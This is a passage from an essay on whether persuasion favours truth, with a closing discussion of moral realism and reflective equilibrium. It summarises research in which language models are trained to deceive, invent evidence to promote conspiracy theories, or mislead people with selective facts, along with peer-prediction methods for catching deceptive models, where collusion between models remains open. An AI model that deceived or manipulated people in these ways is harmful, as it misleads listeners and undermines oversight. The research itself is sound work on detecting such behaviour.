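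In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to compete on Brier scores, to compete on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, the people predicting the panel were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the people predicting the panel did slightly worse than those scored on the outcomes.

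This is good evidence that the method can replace an outcome for a while. But the panel was chosen for earlier scores on real outcomes, so the method still depended partly on an answer key. In the extinction tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, thinks this might justify giving their estimates more weight, but also offers a less flattering explanation. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

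Suppose two panels of philosophers use reciprocal scoring on the population ethics question of whether a trillion people at level 3 are better than ten billion at level 100. A philosopher who accepts the three-step proof, but knows that most of the other panel rejects its conclusion, scores best by predicting rejection. Nobody can choose the panels by their record of correct moral answers. Nobody can play Anna's part either, because philosophers who work hard on the question reach different answers.

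*Reciprocal Scoring* assumes that each forecaster receives a signal equal to the truth plus random error, and that more effort makes the error smaller. Averaging a hundred independent signals then makes the typical error ten times smaller. But if everyone's moral intuitions also share a bias, from upbringing or any other source, averaging does not reduce it, and the philosophers would predict one another very well even though their answers were all off by the same amount.

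### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Reciprocal scoring gives a person with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. The psychologist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, a method designed to remove this reason. It asks each person to give an answer and predict how many others will give each answer. People score well if their own answer is more common than the group predicted, and they get a separate reward for predicting accurately.

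Imagine asking 100 people whether 91 is prime. Sixty say that it is, and expect 80% of the group to agree with them. The other forty have noticed that 7 times 13 is 91. They know that this is easy to miss, so they expect 70% to say that it is prime. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. (The method uses a geometric average, which here rounds to the same percentages as an ordinary one.)

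| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 60% | 76% | −0.2 |
| Not prime | 40% | 24% | +0.5 |

The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that 91 is prime might expect 80% of people to agree, and expect those who disagree to predict a lower figure. She then expects her answer to be more common than the average prediction, so she has no reason to give a different one. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and draw the same conclusions when they hold the same opinion. Some evidence suggests that the method works in practice. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Frank and others in which it made answers to online surveys more honest.

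Prelec and others later used the same two questions to choose an answer for the whole group. They chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share is higher than people predicted, rather than the most popular one. In the example this is "not prime", although most of the group says "prime". The method works because people who know the right answer often also know why others get it wrong, while people who are wrong don't realise they have missed something.

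The method can also favour a mistaken minority. Suppose that 10 people in 100 believe that the Moon landings were faked, and expect 20% of the group to agree. The other 90 expect only 4% to believe this. The average prediction is 5.6%, below the actual 10%, so the belief is surprisingly popular. The believers have no special knowledge about the Moon, but they differ from the majority in how common they expect their belief to be. This difference breaks the assumption of common background beliefs, but an organiser who has only the answers and predictions may not be able to detect it.

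On the population question, suppose 30 philosophers in 100 say the larger population is better. They expect 25% of the group to give that answer, and the other 70 expect 15%. The average prediction is 18%, which is below the actual 30%, so the minority's answer is surprisingly popular. Perhaps the minority has understood the three-step proof and can see why others resist its conclusion. Or perhaps philosophers who accept strange conclusions spend a lot of time together and know how many of them there are. The numbers are the same in both cases, and we can't check which explanation is right as we can with 91, by multiplying 7 by 13.

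The truth serum is still useful for moral questions if the aim is to learn what people really think. It gives a philosopher who is embarrassed to accept the Repugnant Conclusion a reason to admit it. A survey that reveals hidden minority views lets others examine the arguments for them, though the score is not evidence that those arguments are good.

### Peer prediction between language models

The truth serum and reciprocal scoring are peer prediction methods, which reward answers according to how they relate to other people's answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied one such method to language models. They aimed to evaluate and train models that are too capable for the available judges to assess reliably.

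Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability that one of them, the target, would give the answer it gave. The expert then reads the answer of another model, the source, and estimates the probability again. The source's reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. If reading the source's answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the reward is ln(2.5), or about 0.92. Every model takes turns as source and target.

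A source that explains a hard problem correctly may help the expert predict where a weaker model will go wrong, while a weaker model's answer is less help in predicting a better model's, so this method does not simply reward agreement. The expert can also be much weaker than the models it scores, because it doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their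 size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

The theory behind the method shows that honest answers are an equilibrium when all the models share the same background beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium when those beliefs differ but the pool of models is large and varied. This result covers a model that deceives alone, but not collusion between models, which Qiu and colleagues leave for further research. Collusion is a serious problem for developers whose models are copies of one another or learned from much the same text.

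The experiments used about 37,000 questions with known answers in 85 subjects, including philosophy. The researchers withheld the answers during training and used them afterwards to measure accuracy, so they could confirm that higher scores went with truer answers. They could not do this for the population question, because it has no known answer. A model that knew a lot about philosophers' opinions could help the expert predict the other models' answers without any insight into which population is better. If all the models swapped "better" and "worse" in every answer, and the expert learned to expect this, the rewards would not change.

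## Experiments on whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Several research groups have recently tried to measure the truth advantage by having language models argue and people judge. A model will argue for either side of a question thousands of times, so researchers can compare roughly equally skilled arguments for true and false claims.

### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question is about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. The answer is day 9. Another is whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into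 the water. It falls. The researchers wanted questions that people find hard, and students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor" and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

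Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who switched answers in the fifth conversation. "Unsure" means the researchers picked a question on which the participant had little confidence. "Confident" means they picked the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser then had to argue for a wrong answer, even if it had argued for correct answers in the earlier conversations.

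| Participant on the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident | No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the answers relied much more on an adviser that had been right than on one that had been wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who didn't see them. In the group that didn't see the answers, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 48% of people to give up a correct answer they had been confident about. The figure for an adviser with a perfect record was 38%, and the difference may be due to chance. Trust in the language models was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback showed people the models' mistakes.

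In the second experiment, even without feedback, participants with the always-wrong adviser rated their adviser as making more incorrect statements than participants with the always-right adviser did. But they followed its advice just as often.

Feedback also had a drawback, because a good record made people more open to false claims. Participants who had watched the adviser be right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer 67% of the time. Jones and colleagues also tested an adviser that only displayed a line naming its answer, with no reasons. After four correct answers, this adviser changed 25% of minds, fewer than the one that held a conversation.

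### When true answers had an advantage

These results concern whom people trust. To see whether true answers are easier to argue for, we need to look at the conversations in which the adviser and the participant disagreed. In those conversations, the adviser was either correcting a participant who was wrong or misleading one who was right.

When participants were unsure, advisers misled them as easily as they corrected them. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, advisers succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment also found no advantage for true answers on the fifth question.

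Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 disagreements with language models from all four experiments, keeping only those in which the adviser's record was no guide to whether it was right this time. The models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. The gap depended heavily on how confident people were beforehand. A statistical model fitted to the pooled data gives these estimates:

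| Participant's confidence beforehand | Success with a true answer | Success with a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Confidence made people who were right much harder to mislead, but made people who were wrong only slightly harder to correct. Those who were confident and right probably often knew something about the subject that helped them spot a bad argument. But confidence was a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If we treat 77% and 60% as the acceptance rates *a* and *b*, a confident person's change of mind multiplies the odds that the new answer is true by only about 1.3.

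True answers seem to persuade better than false ones only in conversation. With people in the third experiment who never saw the correct answers, advisers in the first four conversations succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. Bare hints succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false.

The sourdough question suggests that conversation makes a false answer harder to defend. A model arguing for day 5 has to explain why a jar that is half full on day 5, and doubles every day, isn't full on day 6. Models defending this answer gave up in 54% of conversations. Models defending a true answer, on any question, gave up in one of 1,467 conversations. Excluding conversations in which the model gave up, the pooled success rates are 81% for true answers and 73% for false ones, and the difference just misses statistical significance. That difference probably understates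 the advantage of true answers, because the model may have given up in some of the excluded conversations in response to a good objection.

In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, who also argued for whichever answer the researchers gave them. In the fifth conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the language model, GPT-5, succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The model did better than people with both, but its lead was larger with false answers. This would be worrying if it held generally, because more skilled persuaders would then leave their listeners less able to tell true from false. The experiment was too small to show whether it does, and the difference between the human and AI results could be due to chance.

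It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from truth itself. Human advisers did worst when arguing for false answers they had earlier rejected, succeeding 26% of the time, compared with 43% for false answers they had chosen themselves. They may have been bad at arguing for things they didn't believe. A language model might likewise argue best for whatever answer it would give to a neutral question. On these questions that answer is the true one, but a model with a mistaken opinion might argue best for that opinion. However, advisers who had got a question wrong argued for the right answer about as successfully as those who had got it right (57% and 55%), which counts against this explanation, at least for people.

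### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could change people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 American adults described a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. The model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

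The first three studies all used GPT-4o. The first used a version without most of the usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The instructions in both studies allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
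|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% | 12% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 23% | 5% |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 6% | 4% |

When the model could say anything, it moved people about equally far in either direction. After a conversation full of invented evidence, one participant in the second study went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

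Instructing the model to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained nearly as effective at arguing against them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory, the model did not really do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but was only 64% as effective as the standard model.

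That remaining effect was substantial and came mostly from accurate statements. A model can pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. To support the theory about aircraft, for example, it could truthfully mention that governments have tried to make clouds produce rain, but omit that water vapour from an engine freezes in cold air. Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth of the individual claims may be only weakly related to the truth of the conclusion.

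In the fourth study, participants talked to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 when it argued against one. For Grok 4 the figures were 21 and 19, and for Gemini 3 Pro they were 16 and 25. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even among people whose theories it was told to support. That advantage for truth came from how the model responded to its instructions and did not require listeners to be better at recognising false arguments.

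### Large changes of mind, corrections and public posts

Although the averages in the first study don't show it, belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced a small rise in belief. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, but found it again with the newer models. These results do show an advantage for the truth if what matters is how often people abandon a view altogether. However, part of the gap may come from the scale, because the average participant began at 55 and so had a little more room to fall than to rise.

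People also gave up their new beliefs when corrected. After a model argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably given them false information, and a second model rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% confidence about the aircraft ended at 10%.

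This is good news about people's willingness to reconsider. But the correction came immediately after the deception, admitted the deception, and depended on a second model that could identify the false claims. People who have heard a misleading moral argument may never hear such an admission, and those who offer to correct them may themselves be wrong.

Costello and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the truth in what people said they would tell others. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories lowered the proportion of people who would post in support of them by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would post against them by 22. Arguments for the theories raised the proportion who would post in support by at most 9 points,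 whichever model generated them.

The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This caution could help public debate on factual questions even when private beliefs are easy to manipulate. It would help less where nobody can show that a post was false. There, people might instead avoid posting unpopular claims, true or false.

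### Selecting for persuasion on political issues

In the experiments described so far, researchers could classify nearly every conclusion as true or false. In the largest experiment, they could check only the supporting claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The conversations raised participants' agreement with those positions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, at least a third of the effect remained a month later.

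The study tested many ways to make the models more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual listener, which many people fear, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more, since models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

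The researchers also trained a separate model, called a reward model, on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, which their developers let others download and modify, this selection added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3.

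Most of the successful methods made the models state more facts, or at least more things that sounded like facts. The number of checkable claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions that the researchers tested. They fact-checked 466,769 of these claims with software, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

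- With the instruction to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- An older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, was 3.5 points less persuasive than the March version, and its claims were accurate about 13 percentage points more often.
- Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points.

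In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22 checkable claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conversations the averages were about 6 claims and 16%.

The evidence is against the idea that lies persuade better than the truth. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. False claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Listeners seem to have responded to how much information they got, with little regard to whether it was accurate. Selecting models for persuasion therefore did not favor accuracy, and accuracy fell as a side effect, which a developer who measured only changes of opinion would have missed.

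More accurate models were not always less persuasive. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Developers can therefore look for ways to improve accuracy without reducing persuasiveness, as long as someone checks the facts.

### From checkable facts to values

An argument for a higher inheritance tax might claim that the tax would raise a certain amount, that few family businesses would have to close, and that equality matters more than people's liberty to choose who inherits their property. An instruction to use only accurate claims restricts what a model can say about the revenue and the businesses. This instruction worked against conspiracy theories because GPT-4o could identify which of its claims were accurate well enough, and because the researchers could then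 check whether it had followed the instruction.

No such check exists for the claim about equality and liberty. The fact-checking in the conspiracy study left out "normative-political evaluations" because software can't look them up. A model told to use only true moral premises would have to rely on the moral opinions it picked up in training. It might become more consistent or more cautious. Costello and colleagues measured a fall in false claims from 23% to 6%, but nobody could measure in a similar way whether the model's premises had become truer.

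Misleading with true facts is also harder to detect in ethics. When a model uses accurate statements to support a false conspiracy theory, we can tell it chose them badly because we know the theory is false. In the argument about inheritance tax, a model might describe in detail how unequally people inherit wealth and say little about the wishes of those who leave it. Someone who cares most about equality would think it had focused on the relevant facts, while someone who cares most about liberty would think it one-sided. We would have to settle their disagreement about values before we could decide which of them is right.

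Models can also persuade people when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points, compared with conversations about something else. After the attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions that invited reflection and recommended credible sources.

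That is closer to how people argue about ethics, and caution is sensible when little is known. But the same techniques could presumably make people doubt a true claim. The experiments did not include a model that argued for the theories, so they can't show whether truth has any advantage when facts are scarce.

In the political experiment, one method appealed to values by connecting the model's position to the listener's own moral beliefs. Models instructed to use this method were less persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. This suggests that much of the persuasion came from facts, even on political questions. The result does not show how people respond to an argument that their values are mistaken, because the method takes those values as given.

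The sourdough question gives a little more reason for hope, because moral positions can also contradict themselves. A conversation can show that someone's principles conflict, as Arrhenius's theorems do for views about populations. A model defending one of those principles may then have to give something up, as the models defending day 5 did. But such a conversation would not expose a mistaken moral view that is consistent.

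People who trust an adviser on facts may also trust it on values, where its advice is harder to check. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, four correct answers were enough for an adviser to talk most people out of a fifth answer that was also correct. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to politics and ethics, where people hold strong views that are part of their identity. If the results do extend to them, an adviser could become more persuasive about values just by being reliable about facts, whether or not its moral judgment was good.

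## What a correct answer to a moral question could be

Before we can say that an adviser has good moral judgment, we need some idea of what makes an answer to a moral question correct. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and each implies something different about how persuasion could mislead people.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. It can treat a disease that would otherwise kill 1,000 people this year, or seal a store of nuclear waste that would otherwise leak and kill 1,000 people 300 years from now. Both figures are certain, and the leak's victims will be born whichever project the government chooses. The remaining question is whether their deaths matter as much as deaths today. "Equal weight" is the claim that they do. Some people would instead discount future deaths, for example by dividing a death's importance by 1.01 for every year before it happens.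 At that rate, one death now counts as much as about 20 deaths 300 years from now. If they divide by 1.03 instead, it counts as much as about 7,100.

### Facts that hold whatever anyone thinks

Derek Parfit thought that when a harm happens has no more moral importance in itself than where it happens, and that this is a truth people can discover. David Enoch defends the same kind of moral realism. Manne and Sobel describe his "Robust Realism" as the view that there are moral truths over and above all the facts about the natural world, and that moral claims represent them. If it is true in this sense that present and future harms deserve equal weight, it would still be true if everyone rejected it, however much they had reflected.

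A process that selects for truth would then favour arguments for equal weight if it is true and arguments against it if it is false. This is hard to test even in imagination, because realists usually think that basic moral truths could not have been different. Arithmetic truths could not have been different either, so we cannot imagine 91 being prime. But we can test a method for identifying primes by also trying it on 97, which is prime, and checking that it gives a different verdict. To do the same in ethics, we would need other moral questions whose answers we already knew. Everyone could agree on a moral claim and be wrong, and no observation would reveal the error. The best sign of failure is indirect. We might find that people hold a moral belief because of something unrelated to whether it is true.

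Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that if realism is right, this is the situation with most of our values. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People almost everywhere judge that they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours, as natural selection would lead us to expect. If we had evolved more like lions, males might sometimes feel they had reason to kill another male's young, and our considered morality would presumably be different too. Street thinks selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, and that culture and reflection then worked on those tendencies, so genes don't fix our moral opinions.

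Realists have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. If there is no relation, our values could match the moral truth only by luck. The other option is that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested that evolution selected us for responding to reasons as it selected giraffes for their long necks. Street answers that this is a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one, because moral truths add nothing to the explanation of our ancestors' survival. Parents who feel that they must protect their children do protect them, and more of those children survive, whether or not the feeling corresponds to any moral fact.

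Evolution could easily explain why people discount the distant future. Nobody born in 300 years can return a favour, and a descendant twelve generations away carries on average about one part in 4,000 of an ancestor's genes. This explanation doesn't establish that future people deserve equal weight, because the case for equal weight relies on judgments that evolution also explains, such as that it is bad to die early. Anyone who uses an evolutionary explanation to discredit one view has to show why the same argument doesn't discredit the other.

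We can't simply fix this by reasoning either. Street points out that in moral reflection we test some of our moral judgments against others, so if all of them are contaminated, so are the ones we use to correct the rest.

Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the option that Street thought scientifically hopeless, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma or the other, depending on whether a certain moral claim is true, for example that pain is usually bad. If it is true, evolution happened to push us towards moral truth by making us dislike pain and think it bad. If it is false, many of our moral beliefs are mistaken, and realists should admit that. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian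 Dilemma* (2011) describes a third reply as common. Evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if Street's argument worked, it would also show that good evidence depends on our attitudes, which few people want to say.

The evolutionary story may be the weakest part of the argument. Street calls it speculative, and Yeo, in *The Scope and Limits of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, argues that some sweeping arguments of this kind lack support because we are badly placed to observe what different evolutionary causes would have produced. Realists still have a problem, though, because Skarsaune considers what follows if a moral claim is true but gives no independent way to find out whether it is.

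### What better-placed people would endorse

Other accounts tie moral truth to idealised human responses. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, is consistent, and has no personal stake or passion that favours particular people. On Michael Smith's account, we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and he hopes that fully rational people would all want the same things.

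On these views, selecting for truth means selecting conclusions that the idealised judges would accept. Real audiences can become somewhat more like those judges. If people stop believing in discounting once they learn a relevant fact, or once they no longer profit from it, that suggests the original argument persuaded them for the wrong reasons. It doesn't prove this, because the next fact they learn might change their minds back.

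Enoch objects that these philosophers have no good reason to idealise at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the objection with Enoch's example of a watch. We replace the battery because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to prefer the responses of calm, informed people if they are more likely to detect something that is already there. But if the responses themselves determine what is right, it is unclear why ours need improving. Enoch grants that idealised responses give more believable results than actual ones, but thinks a theory needs more support than that. He also allows that philosophers who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value have a better answer to his objection.

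Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. A careful organiser would have people cleanse their palates between samples and would vary the order. These precautions don't require anyone to think that one flavour is best regardless of what the tasters like. They make sure that each person is responding to the flavour and not to the toothpaste they used that morning. Enoch disputes this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

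Sobel's reply is convincing about what is good for the person doing the tasting, which is the case he defends. It helps less with the nuclear waste, because someone could understand exactly what it would be like to die of radiation poisoning in 300 years and still wonder how much that death should count against one today. The idealisation may also settle that question in advance. Firth's observer does not favour particular people. If we add that the observer does not favour particular dates, it follows almost at once that the two deaths count equally, but without that addition it may not. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, raises a related difficulty for Smith. Seeing a colour is a reaction that the object produces in us, but a responsible person reaches a moral view by weighing many considerations. It is then natural to think that the considerations make the answer right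 and the person's response only registers them.

Constructivists start from each person's own values. In the version Street uses as an example, you have a reason to do something if you would still think so after bringing your values into balance with one another. On this view, evolution is no threat, because it supplied the values from which the truth is built. An argument misleads you if it gets you to accept something the rest of your values would make you reject.

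The drawback is that a person who cares only about those now alive, and is consistent about it, makes no mistake in letting the waste leak. Street accepts this kind of consequence in later work. She argues that perfectly consistent people with appalling or bizarre values would be much stranger than we tend to imagine, so we should not put much trust in our feeling that they must be mistaken. That may be true of someone indifferent to their own agony, but people who care little about the year 2326 are not strange.

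### Surviving inquiry and winning agreement

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, connected truth with the opinion that investigators would eventually agree on. Cheryl Misak has applied a version of this idea to ethics. She holds that a true belief would stand up to all the evidence, experience and argument that further inquiry could bring, and that moral evidence includes people's experience of how others treat them. A country that settles its waste policy without listening to anyone who lives near the storage site has therefore tested that policy badly. Selecting for truth means keeping the conclusions that survive the widest range of challenges. The selection has failed if a later challenge overturns a conclusion, or if the conclusion lasted only because somebody excluded its challengers.

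A very persuasive falsehood might also survive scrutiny. Suppose a flaw in human minds makes some argument for discounting irresistible, so every generation examines it afresh and accepts it. A realist would say everyone is wrong, while a pragmatist seems forced to call the belief true.

Pragmatists can reply that inquiry includes studying the inquirers. Psychologists could ask why the argument works so well, whether the same trick also works for conclusions that everyone knows are false, and whether some people are immune to it. If the belief survived all of that, as it would have to, and nothing anyone could ever discover would count against it, a pragmatist would ask what we mean by calling it false. This is a reasonable defence of the theory of truth, but it gives little help to anyone judging arguments now, because we can't yet tell a belief that would last forever from one that people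 will abandon next year. The experience of the people whom the waste would kill is highly relevant, but it would become available only after the government had decided.

Jürgen Habermas argues that a factual claim can be false however well people have justified it, because the world is independent of what they agree on. He thinks moral norms have no such independent standard. A norm is right if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open discussion, where nobody is excluded, deceived or pressured and people are persuaded only by the better argument. Selecting for rightness would then mean selecting norms that could win agreement under those conditions, which real public debates only partly meet. Evidence that someone was left out or manipulated would be evidence that the selection had failed.

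By this standard the government's choice is hard to get right, since half of the people it affects do not exist yet. Others would have to speak for these future people, and might disagree about what they would accept. The standard also faces a problem like the one about the watch. If the participants agree because they have heard good reasons for sealing the waste, then those reasons seem to make the policy right, and the agreement seems to be only a sign that it is right. Habermas's defenders can answer that a moral reason is good only if it is acceptable from everyone's point of view, and that no one can work this out alone. That explains why discussion is needed, but it leaves open whether agreement makes the answer correct or only helps people find it.

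### If there is no single answer, or none at all

A relativist thinks that giving future people equal weight can be correct by one society's standards and incorrect by another's. On this view, an argument misleads people if it misapplies their own standards. This seems to make every reformer wrong by definition, since reformers oppose what their society accepts. Relativists can reply that a society's standards include principles that its habits may violate. For example, a country that condemns polluting a river because it harms people downstream may be committed to more concern for future people than its waste policy shows.

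Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that moral claims don't describe facts. Someone who asserts equal weight is expressing an attitude, or a plan to treat deaths alike no matter when they happen. A standard objection is that someone can say "if equal weight is correct, the government should seal the waste" without expressing any attitude to equal weight, yet the sentence can serve as a premise in a valid argument. Expressivists answer that plans can conflict just as beliefs can, so there can be a logic of plans. They can also say "I may be wrong about equal weight", meaning that I might give it up if I were better informed or more careful. Selecting for truth would then mean selecting attitudes that people would keep after this kind of improvement.

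The essay *The despair of normative realism bot* separates the claim that moral judgments could be true only if there were moral facts beyond the natural world from the claim that such facts exist. Enoch accepts both. The error theorist J. L. Mackie accepted roughly the first and denied the second, and concluded that ordinary moral judgments are false. On his view, it would be false that a death today matters more than a later one, and also false that the two matter equally, so a process that selected for truth would persuade people to give up both beliefs.

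Most people are more certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong than they are of any premise in Mackie's argument, and many philosophers think that is a good reason to reject the argument. An error theorist can reply that evolution and upbringing would have made us certain whether or not it was true. If error theory is true, the government would still have to spend the money on something, and its citizens could still argue about what they want and how to live together, but they would have to stop thinking of the result as a moral discovery.

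### An instrument that nobody has calibrated

Most moral philosophers, whatever they think moral truth is, look for it using reflective equilibrium. John Rawls named this method and gave it its standard form, and it is the usual response to Arrhenius's theorems. It begins with considered judgments, those we make when we are informed and calm and have nothing to gain. We look for principles that would account for these judgments, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, we can revise either. In the "wide" version, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant scientific findings.

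Suppose you accept a discount rate of 1% a year because it sounds modest. You also judge that it would be monstrous to let 19 people die in 300 years to save one person today. But your discount rate implies that you should let them die, since it counts one death now as much as nearly 20 then. You could make your views consistent by abandoning discounting, lowering the rate, or deciding that the case is not so monstrous after all.

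Critics object that a balanced set of beliefs may still be false. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the judgments we feel most confident about are the most credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the extreme example of a person who begins with the considered judgment that morality requires killing at random. The standard method does not rule out that judgment at the start, and someone committed to it firmly enough could still hold it at the end. Defenders reply that no method protects against every bad starting point, since a scientist who will not give up creationism can also follow the outward steps of research and reach nonsensical conclusions.

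In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) agrees that the method has the same form as scientific reasoning, in which theory and data correct each other. But scientists can check the instruments that supply their data. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics could ask whether the telescope had created them. In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe recounts the argument that the proper response was to point the telescope at objects of known size and shape and see what distortions it introduced.

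Cummins thinks that nobody can calibrate philosophical intuitions, because we would need access to the right answers that was independent of intuition. Experts' intuitions can't provide it, because nobody has calibrated those either, and cases on which everyone already agrees are no test. A complete and well-supported theory of the subject might provide it, but if we had one, we could consult it directly and wouldn't need intuitions. This is another form of the problem of the missing answer key, and it applies to the judgments people use to decide whether a moral argument is good.

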